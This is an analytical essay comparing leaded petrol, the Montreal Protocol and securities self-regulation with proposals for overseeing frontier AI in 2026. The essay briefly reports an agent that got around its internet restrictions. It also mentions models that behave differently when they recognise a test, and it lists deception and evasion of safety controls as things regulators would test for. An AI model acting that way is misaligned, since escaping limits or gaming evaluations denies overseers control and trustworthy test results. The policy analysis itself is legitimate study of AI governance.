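The agency's economists had made an unusually strong case for the cut. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated that the cut would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of nearly $8 billion. About $5.9 billion of that came from lower blood pressure in adults, for which the evidence was new and disputed. The remaining benefits were still about three times the cost. They included roughly $900 million in car maintenance, because leaded fuel corroded exhausts and spark plugs, and $600 million for children's medical care and remedial teaching. The children's figure did not include later earnings lost because of lead exposure.

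Schwartz (1994) later wrote that these estimates neutralised the argument about cost, so the debate turned to timing. He contrasted this with lead paint, which the housing department had largely failed to remove. He was judging his own work. Paint is also a harder problem, because it is spread over millions of homes, while petrol comes from a few hundred refineries.

Refiners could also trade lead rights. Suppose the limit is 0.5 grams per gallon and one refiner makes 100 million gallons of leaded petrol at 0.3 grams. It has used 20 million grams less than its allowance and can sell that amount to an older refinery that makes 50 million gallons at 0.9 grams. Together they use 75 million grams, the same as if both had met the limit, but the refinery that can cut lead more cheaply makes more of the cuts. From 1985 refiners could keep unused rights for use until the end of 1987, which the EPA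 expected to save them more than $200 million. Trading was unlikely to create dangerous local concentrations of lead, because petrol from different refineries is mixed and sold widely.

Lead in Americans' blood fell along with lead in petrol. National surveys showed that it dropped by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, as Annest and colleagues reported in a 1983 paper listed in the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*. By 1991 the average level was 78% lower than in the late 1970s. Food companies also stopped soldering cans with lead over the same years, so petrol does not account for the whole decline. The companies that sold the additive still tried to reverse the cuts in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group that had fought them. A complete American ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

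### The last country

In 2002 drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol, according to UNEP, the United Nations environment agency. UNEP began helping governments phase it out that year. The remaining trade was profitable for its suppliers, and in 2010 the chemical company Innospec pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia, where the payments had helped it keep selling the lead additive. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021.

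DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reported UNEP's estimate that the end of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. The estimate comes from a model and is much less certain than the fall in blood lead. The "official end" covers only cars, and many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

The United States set its first national limit on lead in petrol 48 years after Henderson's warning, and the limit that removed almost all the lead about 60 years after it. Ignorance explains part of the delay, but Henderson had identified the right question in 1925, and the committee of 1926 had asked for the studies that might have answered it.

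### The burden of proof for AI

Patterson and Needleman could work without the industry's permission because anyone could collect seawater or teeth. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own models' scores. The scores came from the company's internal code and nobody outside could verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Independent evaluators working inside the companies could do some of this checking.

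The other lesson concerns the burden of proof. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures kill people have long used safety cases. OpenAI endorsed the idea for AI on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a few days after it had paused training of its most capable models because an agent got around its internet restrictions. It argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.) This would reverse Kehoe's rule, because the developer would have to justify continuing.

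OpenAI's guidelines cover training but not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague in a different role from the author's would look for flaws in each safety case and write a dissent, and several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the training run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims. This is more demanding than any procedure Ethyl adopted, but the people with the veto would still work for the company that profits from the model.

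A more basic objection is that nobody may be able to prove a frontier model safe. OpenAI concedes that it will be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that they rely on a list of risks, which can omit the failure that matters. Tests are limited too, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. A regulator that insisted on proof could end up banning such models indefinitely, while accepting whatever evidence developers could supply could make the requirement a formality.

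The petrol case does not show whether requiring companies to prove safety in advance works, because the Clean Air Act never required this of Ethyl. It left the burden of proof on the EPA but made that burden easier to meet. The replacement additive, MTBE, also gives reason to be cautious about advance assurances. It looked like an environmental improvement, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks into groundwater. McGarity (2019), in *MTBE*, identifies five decisions at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage, so a lack of foresight was not the only cause.

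Still, the court's reasoning offers a partial answer. The court did not require certainty of harm before a rule, and a regulator could likewise allow a training run without certainty of safety, if the developer shows that the risk stays below a set level. This standard is easiest to apply when the possible damage is limited. thezvi suggests that some interference with other people's systems might be acceptable if OpenAI could pay for the damage and did, but not if the damage had no upper limit. For a catastrophe, the acceptable probability would be so low that current tests could hardly show that a run meets the standard.

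By 18 November, OpenAI had also said, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had introduced safety cases and that they slowed its releases. Twelve days later, its *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared standards requiring companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing set levels of capability. The company wanted to keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones, but it left open who would enforce the standards and what part governments would play. Without a binding rule, a developer that finds its own safety case too hard to make can lower the standard.

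## The Montreal Protocol, and why climate agreements have worked less well

Congress could limit the lead in American petrol on its own, but protecting the ozone layer required countries to act together, because gases from every country mix in the same atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the layer, 13 years after the first credible warning, and nearly all of them have kept to it.

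### From spray cans to a treaty

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable. Aerosol cans later became the largest use. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine atoms. Each atom would destroy ozone in a chain of reactions that left the chlorine free to start again. Nobody had yet observed any such loss. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative" (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

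American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, which cost them little. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols. The US rule came four years after the warning, compared with 48 years for leaded petrol.

European governments preferred voluntary codes. The British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large CFC producer, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. American resolve weakened too. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to copy its ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The talks stalled, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but not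 to any cuts.

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% between 1957 and 1984. This "ozone hole" was the triggering event, although nobody could yet explain it. By the time governments signed the protocol in September 1987, a major scientific review had concluded that continued growth in CFCs would eventually destroy much of the ozone layer, but scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs had caused the hole or whether ozone was declining worldwide. A panel set up by NASA answered yes to both questions in 1988.

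DuPont began to support an international limit on CFCs in 1986. Sunstein considers its reasons unclear, but CFCs were not especially profitable, the company had its reputation to protect, and American producers expected to do well from selling substitutes. Inside the Reagan administration, budget officials resisted deep cuts until the president's economic advisers calculated that preventing skin-cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. The United States then proposed a 95% cut and the European Community proposed a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998.

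### How the protocol works

The protocol requires permanent cuts in both the production and the consumption of listed chemicals. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its target by closing a factory and importing the chemicals instead.

Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then vote to speed up the cuts for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the vote binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. By 1998 members had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times, according to Barrett (2008) in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use. Developed countries did so by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

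India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for more than 90% of its CFCs. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members set up a fund to cover the cost of switching. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

Members may not trade in the listed chemicals, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Negotiators also planned to extend this ban to products made with CFCs but not containing any. Experts judged this impractical, and the extension never took effect. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the restrictions they did adopt, because the threat was enough.

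The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market as it closed the old one. ICI came to support controls when it saw this. The replacements included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. As Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, the protocol encouraged the use of HFCs for decades. Members did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

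Compliance has been good but not perfect. Russia missed its deadline for ending CFC production and complied later, with foreign money and under threat of trade restrictions. In 2018 scientists sampling the air found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. As with atmospheric nuclear tests, other countries could detect a violation without sending inspectors.

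The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. One small hole is weak evidence of recovery, and WMO (2025) attributed 2024's small hole partly to natural variation. Paul Newman, a NASA veteran quoted by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, describes a longer trend in which the holes form later, break up earlier and are getting smaller. Scientists are due to submit their next full assessment on 31 December 2026, according to a timetable from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere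 agency.

### What a trade penalty changes

In the earlier example, states A and B each gained 9 by continuing a harmful activity, whatever the other did, so both continued. Now suppose a state that restrains itself refuses to trade with one that doesn't, and each loses 12 without this trade. If neither restrains itself, they trade as before.

| | B restrains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −42, B gets −3 |
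| **A continues** | A gets −3, B gets −42 | A gets −21, B gets −21 |

If B restrains itself, A now gets 0 by doing the same and −3 by continuing, so A restrains itself too. But if B continues, A gets −42 by restraining itself and −21 by continuing, so A continues. It is therefore stable for both states to restrain themselves and also for both to continue. The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each government mainly needs to be confident that the other will join.

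The economist Scott Barrett developed this analysis of the Montreal Protocol, and *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) compares coordination with other ways of sustaining treaties. With more countries, the trade restriction produces a tipping point. Suppose there are 21 equal states, each still gains 9 by continuing to pollute, and trade with each of the other 20 is worth 1. Treaty members trade only with each other, as do outsiders.

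| Others that have joined | Trade A loses by joining | Trade A loses by staying out | A's better choice, counting the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 15 | 5 | Stay out, by 19 |
| **14** | 6 | 14 | Stay out, by 1 |
| **15** | 5 | 15 | Join, by 1 |
| **20** | 0 | 20 | Join, by 11 |

A does better by staying out until 15 others have joined, after which it and every remaining state do better by joining. While fewer than ten others have joined, the penalty discourages joining, because a new member loses more trade than it keeps. With 11 to 14 others in, the penalty favours joining, but by less than the 9 that A gains by continuing. Paying a state 4 to join would lower the tipping point from 15 to 13, which is one reason for having a fund. The Montreal Protocol also took effect only when at least 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no state had to start alone.

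The penalty also has to be large enough. If trade with each state were worth only 0.4, a state that stayed out while all 20 others joined would lose 8 in trade but gain 9 by not joining. Members have to be willing to impose the penalty even though it hurts them too. Barrett thinks the CFC threat was credible because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem called leakage. Members therefore had their own reason to stop buying from outsiders.

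Project Syndicate's *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* (2024), by Barrett and others, finds the same feedback in the rules on oil pollution from ships, and reports that more than 99% of oil is now shipped in compliance with them.

### Kyoto and Paris

The 1992 United Nations climate convention set no numerical limits on emissions, largely because the United States opposed them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut greenhouse gases by about 5% on average from their 1990 level by 2008 to 2012, but required no cuts from developing countries. Cihon and colleagues note that the protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Russia ratified it, but its economy had shrunk so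 much that its emissions were far below its limit, which gave it surplus permits to sell.

Kyoto's penalty for non-compliance was weak because each country had to agree to its own limit for the next period. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in that period. But if other members proposed a new limit of 1,000 tonnes, it could hold out for 1,130, accept the penalty and still emit 1,000. Barrett called this a "phantom" penalty. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it was leaving the protocol.

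The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming well below 2 °C. Each government chooses its own target and reports on its progress. Cihon and colleagues argue that negotiators weakened the legal obligations so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice. UNEP's Emissions Gap Report 2025 projected warming of about 2.8 °C this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments kept all their pledges.

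Adding a trade penalty to a climate treaty would be harder than it was for CFCs. Customs officers can check a short list of chemicals and the products that contain them, but making almost anything releases carbon dioxide. Making two identical steel bars can release very different amounts, depending on how each factory got its electricity. Restricting goods based on these emissions would be like banning products made with CFCs, an idea the ozone experts gave up on. Barrett also warns that a blunt restriction on all trade might look illegitimate and start a trade war. He recommends separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. The Kigali Amendment is an example. WMO counts 164 parties to it and expects it to prevent up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

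### What the United States stood to gain

Barrett's argument is about how the treaties were designed, while Sunstein looks at what the United States expected to gain from each. Sunstein's figures are in billions of 1985 dollars for ozone and billions of 1990 dollars for climate.

| | Montreal Protocol | United States alone makes the Montreal cuts | Kyoto Protocol | United States alone makes the Kyoto cuts |
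|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefits to the United States** | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| **Costs to the United States** | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| **Net** | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

On these figures, cutting CFCs would have brought the United States a net benefit even if no other country had cut them, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone. Kyoto would have brought it a net loss even with full compliance.

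The ozone figures come from the EPA, which may have wanted the treaty to look worthwhile. They depend on a forecast of more than five million American skin-cancer deaths by 2165 and on a low discount rate, which gives distant benefits more weight. But even if the benefits were 65 times smaller, acting alone would still have roughly broken even.

The Kyoto figures are less certain. They draw on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the American cost between $91 billion and $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade permits. The benefit is small mainly because Kyoto required so little. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. The table therefore does not estimate the value of a stronger climate treaty, and Sunstein thinks a well-designed one would benefit the world. He claims only that senators had a rough sense of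 how the costs compared with the benefits, not that they used these numbers.

Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more governments would have to do about it. Orszag and Dinan (2008) added that cheaper ways of cutting emissions would lower the total cost but would probably not change which countries benefit most. Both points help explain why a treaty copied from Montreal might not have worked for climate.

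Sunstein's figures explain why the United States pushed for an ozone treaty better than they explain why other countries joined. The EPA expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty. American cuts alone would have been worth their cost because they delayed the damage, but growing emissions elsewhere would eventually have caused nearly all of it. The trade penalty and fund that Barrett describes better explain why those other countries joined.

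### Could an AI agreement follow Montreal?

The first difficulty is finding a substitute. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it. Customers of frontier AI companies pay for capability, which is often what makes a model dangerous, since a model that finds software flaws for engineers can also find them for attackers. Some buyers could manage with narrower systems, such as a translation model that cannot write software, but these would not satisfy a government that wants the strongest model for its armed forces or a company that wants to automate research.

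Safer methods of building equally capable models would be a closer equivalent to the replacements for CFCs. If one developer had such methods and its rivals did not, it would gain from a rule that required them, much as DuPont expected to gain from selling replacements. OpenAI's recent call for shared safety standards follows some of this logic. But DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, while frontier models are most of what OpenAI sells. The experience with HFCs is also a reason to test a substitute for new harms before a treaty encourages everyone to adopt it.

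In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a market-access penalty for AI. An international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Certified countries could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling specialised chips to those countries. The chip restriction would be easier to enforce, since chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. The import ban would have the same problem as the abandoned ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but cannot tell whether an engineer used a foreign AI model to design it.

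The size of the penalty also matters. Because AI has two dominant powers, the first table is a better guide than the second. In that table, a trade loss of 12 worked only because a country gained 9 by continuing. If Washington or Beijing thought a lead in AI was worth 100, the same loss would not deter it. The threat to withhold chips is also weaker against China than it would otherwise be, because the United States already restricts chip exports there. A penalty could do more to bring smaller countries into an agreement that the United States and China had already made.

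Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement in which NATO members and China limit the computing power used to train a model. In his pessimistic case, the great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. In that respect, the agreement would resemble Kyoto more than Montreal. He adds that a good reputation is worth most where countries still gain from trading with each other, but is unsure whether countries with advanced AI would still need to trade with those without it.

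Whether a country would benefit from restricting AI on its own depends on where the harm falls. A government that requires companies to test models before its own hospitals and banks use them protects its citizens even if no other country does the same. But if the main danger is a catastrophe that a model from any country could cause, restraint in one country would mostly delay it. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped and China continued at the same pace, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months. That time might be valuable, but nobody has produced an estimate for AI comparable to the EPA's figures for ozone, and the American government would also weigh the loss of its lead.

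The ozone problem had other advantages that AI lacks. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that was easy to explain, strong scientific agreement about its causes and solutions, and available substitutes for the chemicals responsible. AI researchers still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what would prevent one.

The protocol's system of review may be easier to borrow. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFCs by half before scientists had explained the ozone hole, then tightened the limits as the evidence improved. An AI treaty could likewise start with a modest limit on training and let members revise it by a vote that binds them all, so they would not have to ratify a new agreement each time training methods improved. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax them. Either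 arrangement would require the United States and China to accept decisions about AI that they could not individually block. The Soviet Union faced a similar demand over the atomic bomb in 1946 and refused to give up its veto.

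## Securities markets and self-regulation: from the 1929 crash to proposals for an AI watchdog

American brokers and banks in the 1920s profited from selling shares and bonds, while their customers bore the losses when the investments proved worthless. As with leaded petrol, Congress could act alone, and it did so from 1933. It then left much of the daily policing to the industry. In 2026 AI companies and American officials proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI.

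### What the crash and the Pecora hearings revealed

In the 1920s no federal law required a company to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Most states had laws against fraudulent offerings, beginning with Kansas in 1911, but a seller could often avoid them by mailing offers from another state. A House committee under Arsène Pujo recommended federal rules for stock exchanges in 1913, but Congress did not pass them. Gould and Van Loo (2025) explain why legislators tend to pass too few laws of this kind. A law to prevent a future crisis imposes costs now, on firms that will lobby against it, and members of Congress think mainly about the next election. Opponents can also argue that the crisis may never come.

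Between September 1929 and July 1932, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 89%. A House committee estimated in 1933 that half of the roughly $50 billion of new securities sold in the United States since the First World War had proved worthless. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) cites the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created five years after the crash, as an example of regulation that arrives only after the damage is clear.

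The 1929 crash alone did not produce a law. President Herbert Hoover preferred to let the New York Stock Exchange reform itself, and more than three years passed without one. Then many banks failed, a new president took office, and a struggling Senate inquiry hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its chief counsel.

Pecora questioned leading bankers in public, using their own firms' records. National City Bank's investment arm had sold $90 million of Peruvian bonds without disclosing its staff's warnings that Peru was a bad risk. Albert Wiggin, the head of Chase National Bank, had made about $4 million by betting against his own bank's shares during the crash. J.P. Morgan had offered shares below the market price to influential people, including a former president. Much of this was legal. Investors learned from the hearings that some bankers had misled them or profited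 from their losses.

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to the public to register them with the government and give buyers a prospectus describing the business and its finances. Officials did not judge whether the securities were a good investment. But if the registration papers contained a serious false statement, buyers could sue the company without proving it had meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks that sold the issue could escape liability only by showing they had checked the papers with reasonable care. This put much of the burden of proof on the seller, whereas Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol had put it on the public.

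The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended disclosure to companies whose shares were already trading on an exchange by requiring them to publish regular reports. It also banned several kinds of price manipulation, let the Federal Reserve limit borrowing to buy shares, and created the SEC to enforce both Acts.

Economists have disagreed about how much disclosure helped. Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared new share issues of the 1920s with those of 1949 to 1955 and found that buyers' average returns relative to the market had improved little. The later returns varied less, as one would expect if buyers were better informed. Critics also disputed his data.

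### Why Congress let dealers police themselves

The 1934 Act left stock exchanges to write rules for their own members and punish violations. William O. Douglas, who became the SEC's chairman in 1937, said the exchanges should lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun behind the door and hoped never to use it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalled his remark in an August 2026 essay on AI regulation.

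Thousands of dealers across the country bought and sold securities by telephone rather than on an exchange. A Senate committee concluded in 1938 that the SEC could police these dealers directly only with far more staff, more branch offices and very detailed rules. The committee also wanted to stop conduct that was unethical but hard to define as a crime, such as charging a naive customer far above the market price. The Maloney Act, passed that year, let dealers form associations that would discipline their own members under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939.

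Membership was voluntary at first, but members could refuse non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a dealer that stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public. The Montreal Protocol's trade restriction later worked similarly. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all such dealers in 1983.

Legislators already had evidence that self-policing could fail. In March 1938, three months before the Maloney Act became law, the public learned that Richard Whitney, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, had embezzled from his customers and from the exchange's fund for the families of dead members. Whitney had led the opposition to the 1934 Act. Some of his associates had known about the thefts for months without reporting him.

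Cato describes how the government's role grew as such gaps became apparent. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review self-regulators' disciplinary decisions and to review and change their rules. That year the SEC also ended the New York Stock Exchange's practice, dating from 1792, of fixing members' minimum commissions.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) was formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run or industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA also licenses the people who sell securities, watches trading for manipulation and settles disputes, and is funded by its members' fees.

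With few exceptions, a firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities for the American public. FINRA's examiners then visit periodically, read the firm's records and check its conduct against the rules. If they find a serious violation, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm or bar an individual from the industry. The accused can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

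These penalties work because membership is compulsory. Suppose a rule costs a firm $50 million a year to obey, and the reputation it gains from belonging to a voluntary body is worth $20 million a year. The firm does better by resigning than by complying. If it must be a member to stay in business, resigning costs it all its profit, so it will comply as long as it still makes a profit after paying the $50 million.

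FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which invites public comment on major changes before approving or rejecting them. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules. He reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. This balance is intended to stop members from controlling their own regulator, a risk illustrated by the experience of FINRA's predecessor in the 1990s.

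### The missing odd eighths

NASD owned and ran the NASDAQ stock market and also policed its dealers. Each dealer quoted a bid, the price at which it would buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. The dealer earned the gap between them, called the spread, at investors' expense. Competition between dealers was supposed to keep the spread small.

American share prices then moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. A dealer who used every eighth could quote a bid of $20 and an ask of $20⅛. If all the dealers used only even eighths (whole dollars, quarters, halves and three-quarters), the smallest possible spread was 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the ask and sold them at an unchanged bid would lose at least $250, instead of as little as $125.

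Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 of the most actively traded NASDAQ shares in 1991. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Comparable shares on other American exchanges did not show this pattern. The two economists could not explain it by trading volume or the other usual influences on spreads, and asked whether dealers were tacitly colluding.

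Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), Christie, Harris and Schultz found that on 27 May dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began using odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. The dealers' costs had not fallen overnight, so costs could not explain the earlier spreads.

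The wide spreads did not prove a conspiracy, since they could survive without any agreement. Many brokers sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price on the market, so a dealer who offered a better price might win few extra orders while reducing everyone's profit. But the Justice Department found evidence, including recorded telephone calls, that traders had pressured colleagues who broke the convention. In July 1996 it settled with 24 firms, which agreed to stop and to let monitors listen to samples of their traders' calls.

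In August 1996, the SEC reported that dealers had too much influence over NASD, which had failed to properly investigate signs of the pricing convention and had enforced other trading rules poorly. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement. It separated its regulatory arm from the market and gave outsiders more seats on its boards. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

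From January 1997, new SEC rules required dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own quotes. Barclay, Christie and colleagues (1999) found in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* that spreads fell by roughly 30%. Adding public representatives to NASD's boards could not by itself have done this, because it would not have made dealers compete with their customers' orders, as the new rules did.

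NASD ran the market and had the expertise, all the quotes that the economists used, and the authority to question dealers. But its members had no reason to complain about a practice that profited them all, and the investors who paid for it could not easily see it. Two academics were able to expose it because outsiders could get the price data, just as Patterson could get seawater and Needleman could get baby teeth.

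### What self-regulation does well

A self-regulator can pay for many more inspections than Congress is usually willing to fund. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8% of the investment advisers registered with it, which do similar work to brokers but have no self-regulatory organisation. That year FINRA and the SEC together examined more than half of brokerage firms. These figures show how often firms were examined, not how much fraud the examiners found, but a firm that expects an inspection every other year has more reason to keep honest records than one that expects an inspection every 12 years.

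FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories so that customers can check them before investing, but it is evidently better at documenting repeat offenders than at removing them. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year.

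### From Hassabis's plan to the White House Accord

The proposals for an AI watchdog followed several improvised interventions by the American government. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The same month, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that both companies called the interventions excessive.

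On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release to be tested for cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safety controls. Submission would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass before it could be released in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

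Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Eastland and Cook's sources said the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body like the one Hassabis had proposed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By late September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight, because a draft executive order lacked enough support inside the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed this from the news site The Information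 without verifying it independently. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
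- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the findings and makes sure that someone fixes any problems

The Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits by different standards. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

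Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Its board committee will "aim" to meet by 31 January as well. A day after the meeting, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that Congress had not yet agreed on what a binding law should contain.

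| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Companies' Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participation** | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary, then compulsory | Voluntary, as no law requires it | Voluntary |
| **Public supervisor** | SEC | A federal agency | None | None with legal power over it |
| **Who checks** | FINRA's examiners | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not settled, but it would set standards for certifying auditors | The company's own team and an auditor it hires |
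| **Legal penalty** | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no release in the United States | None announced | None |

### Expertise, conflicts of interest and the need for a statute

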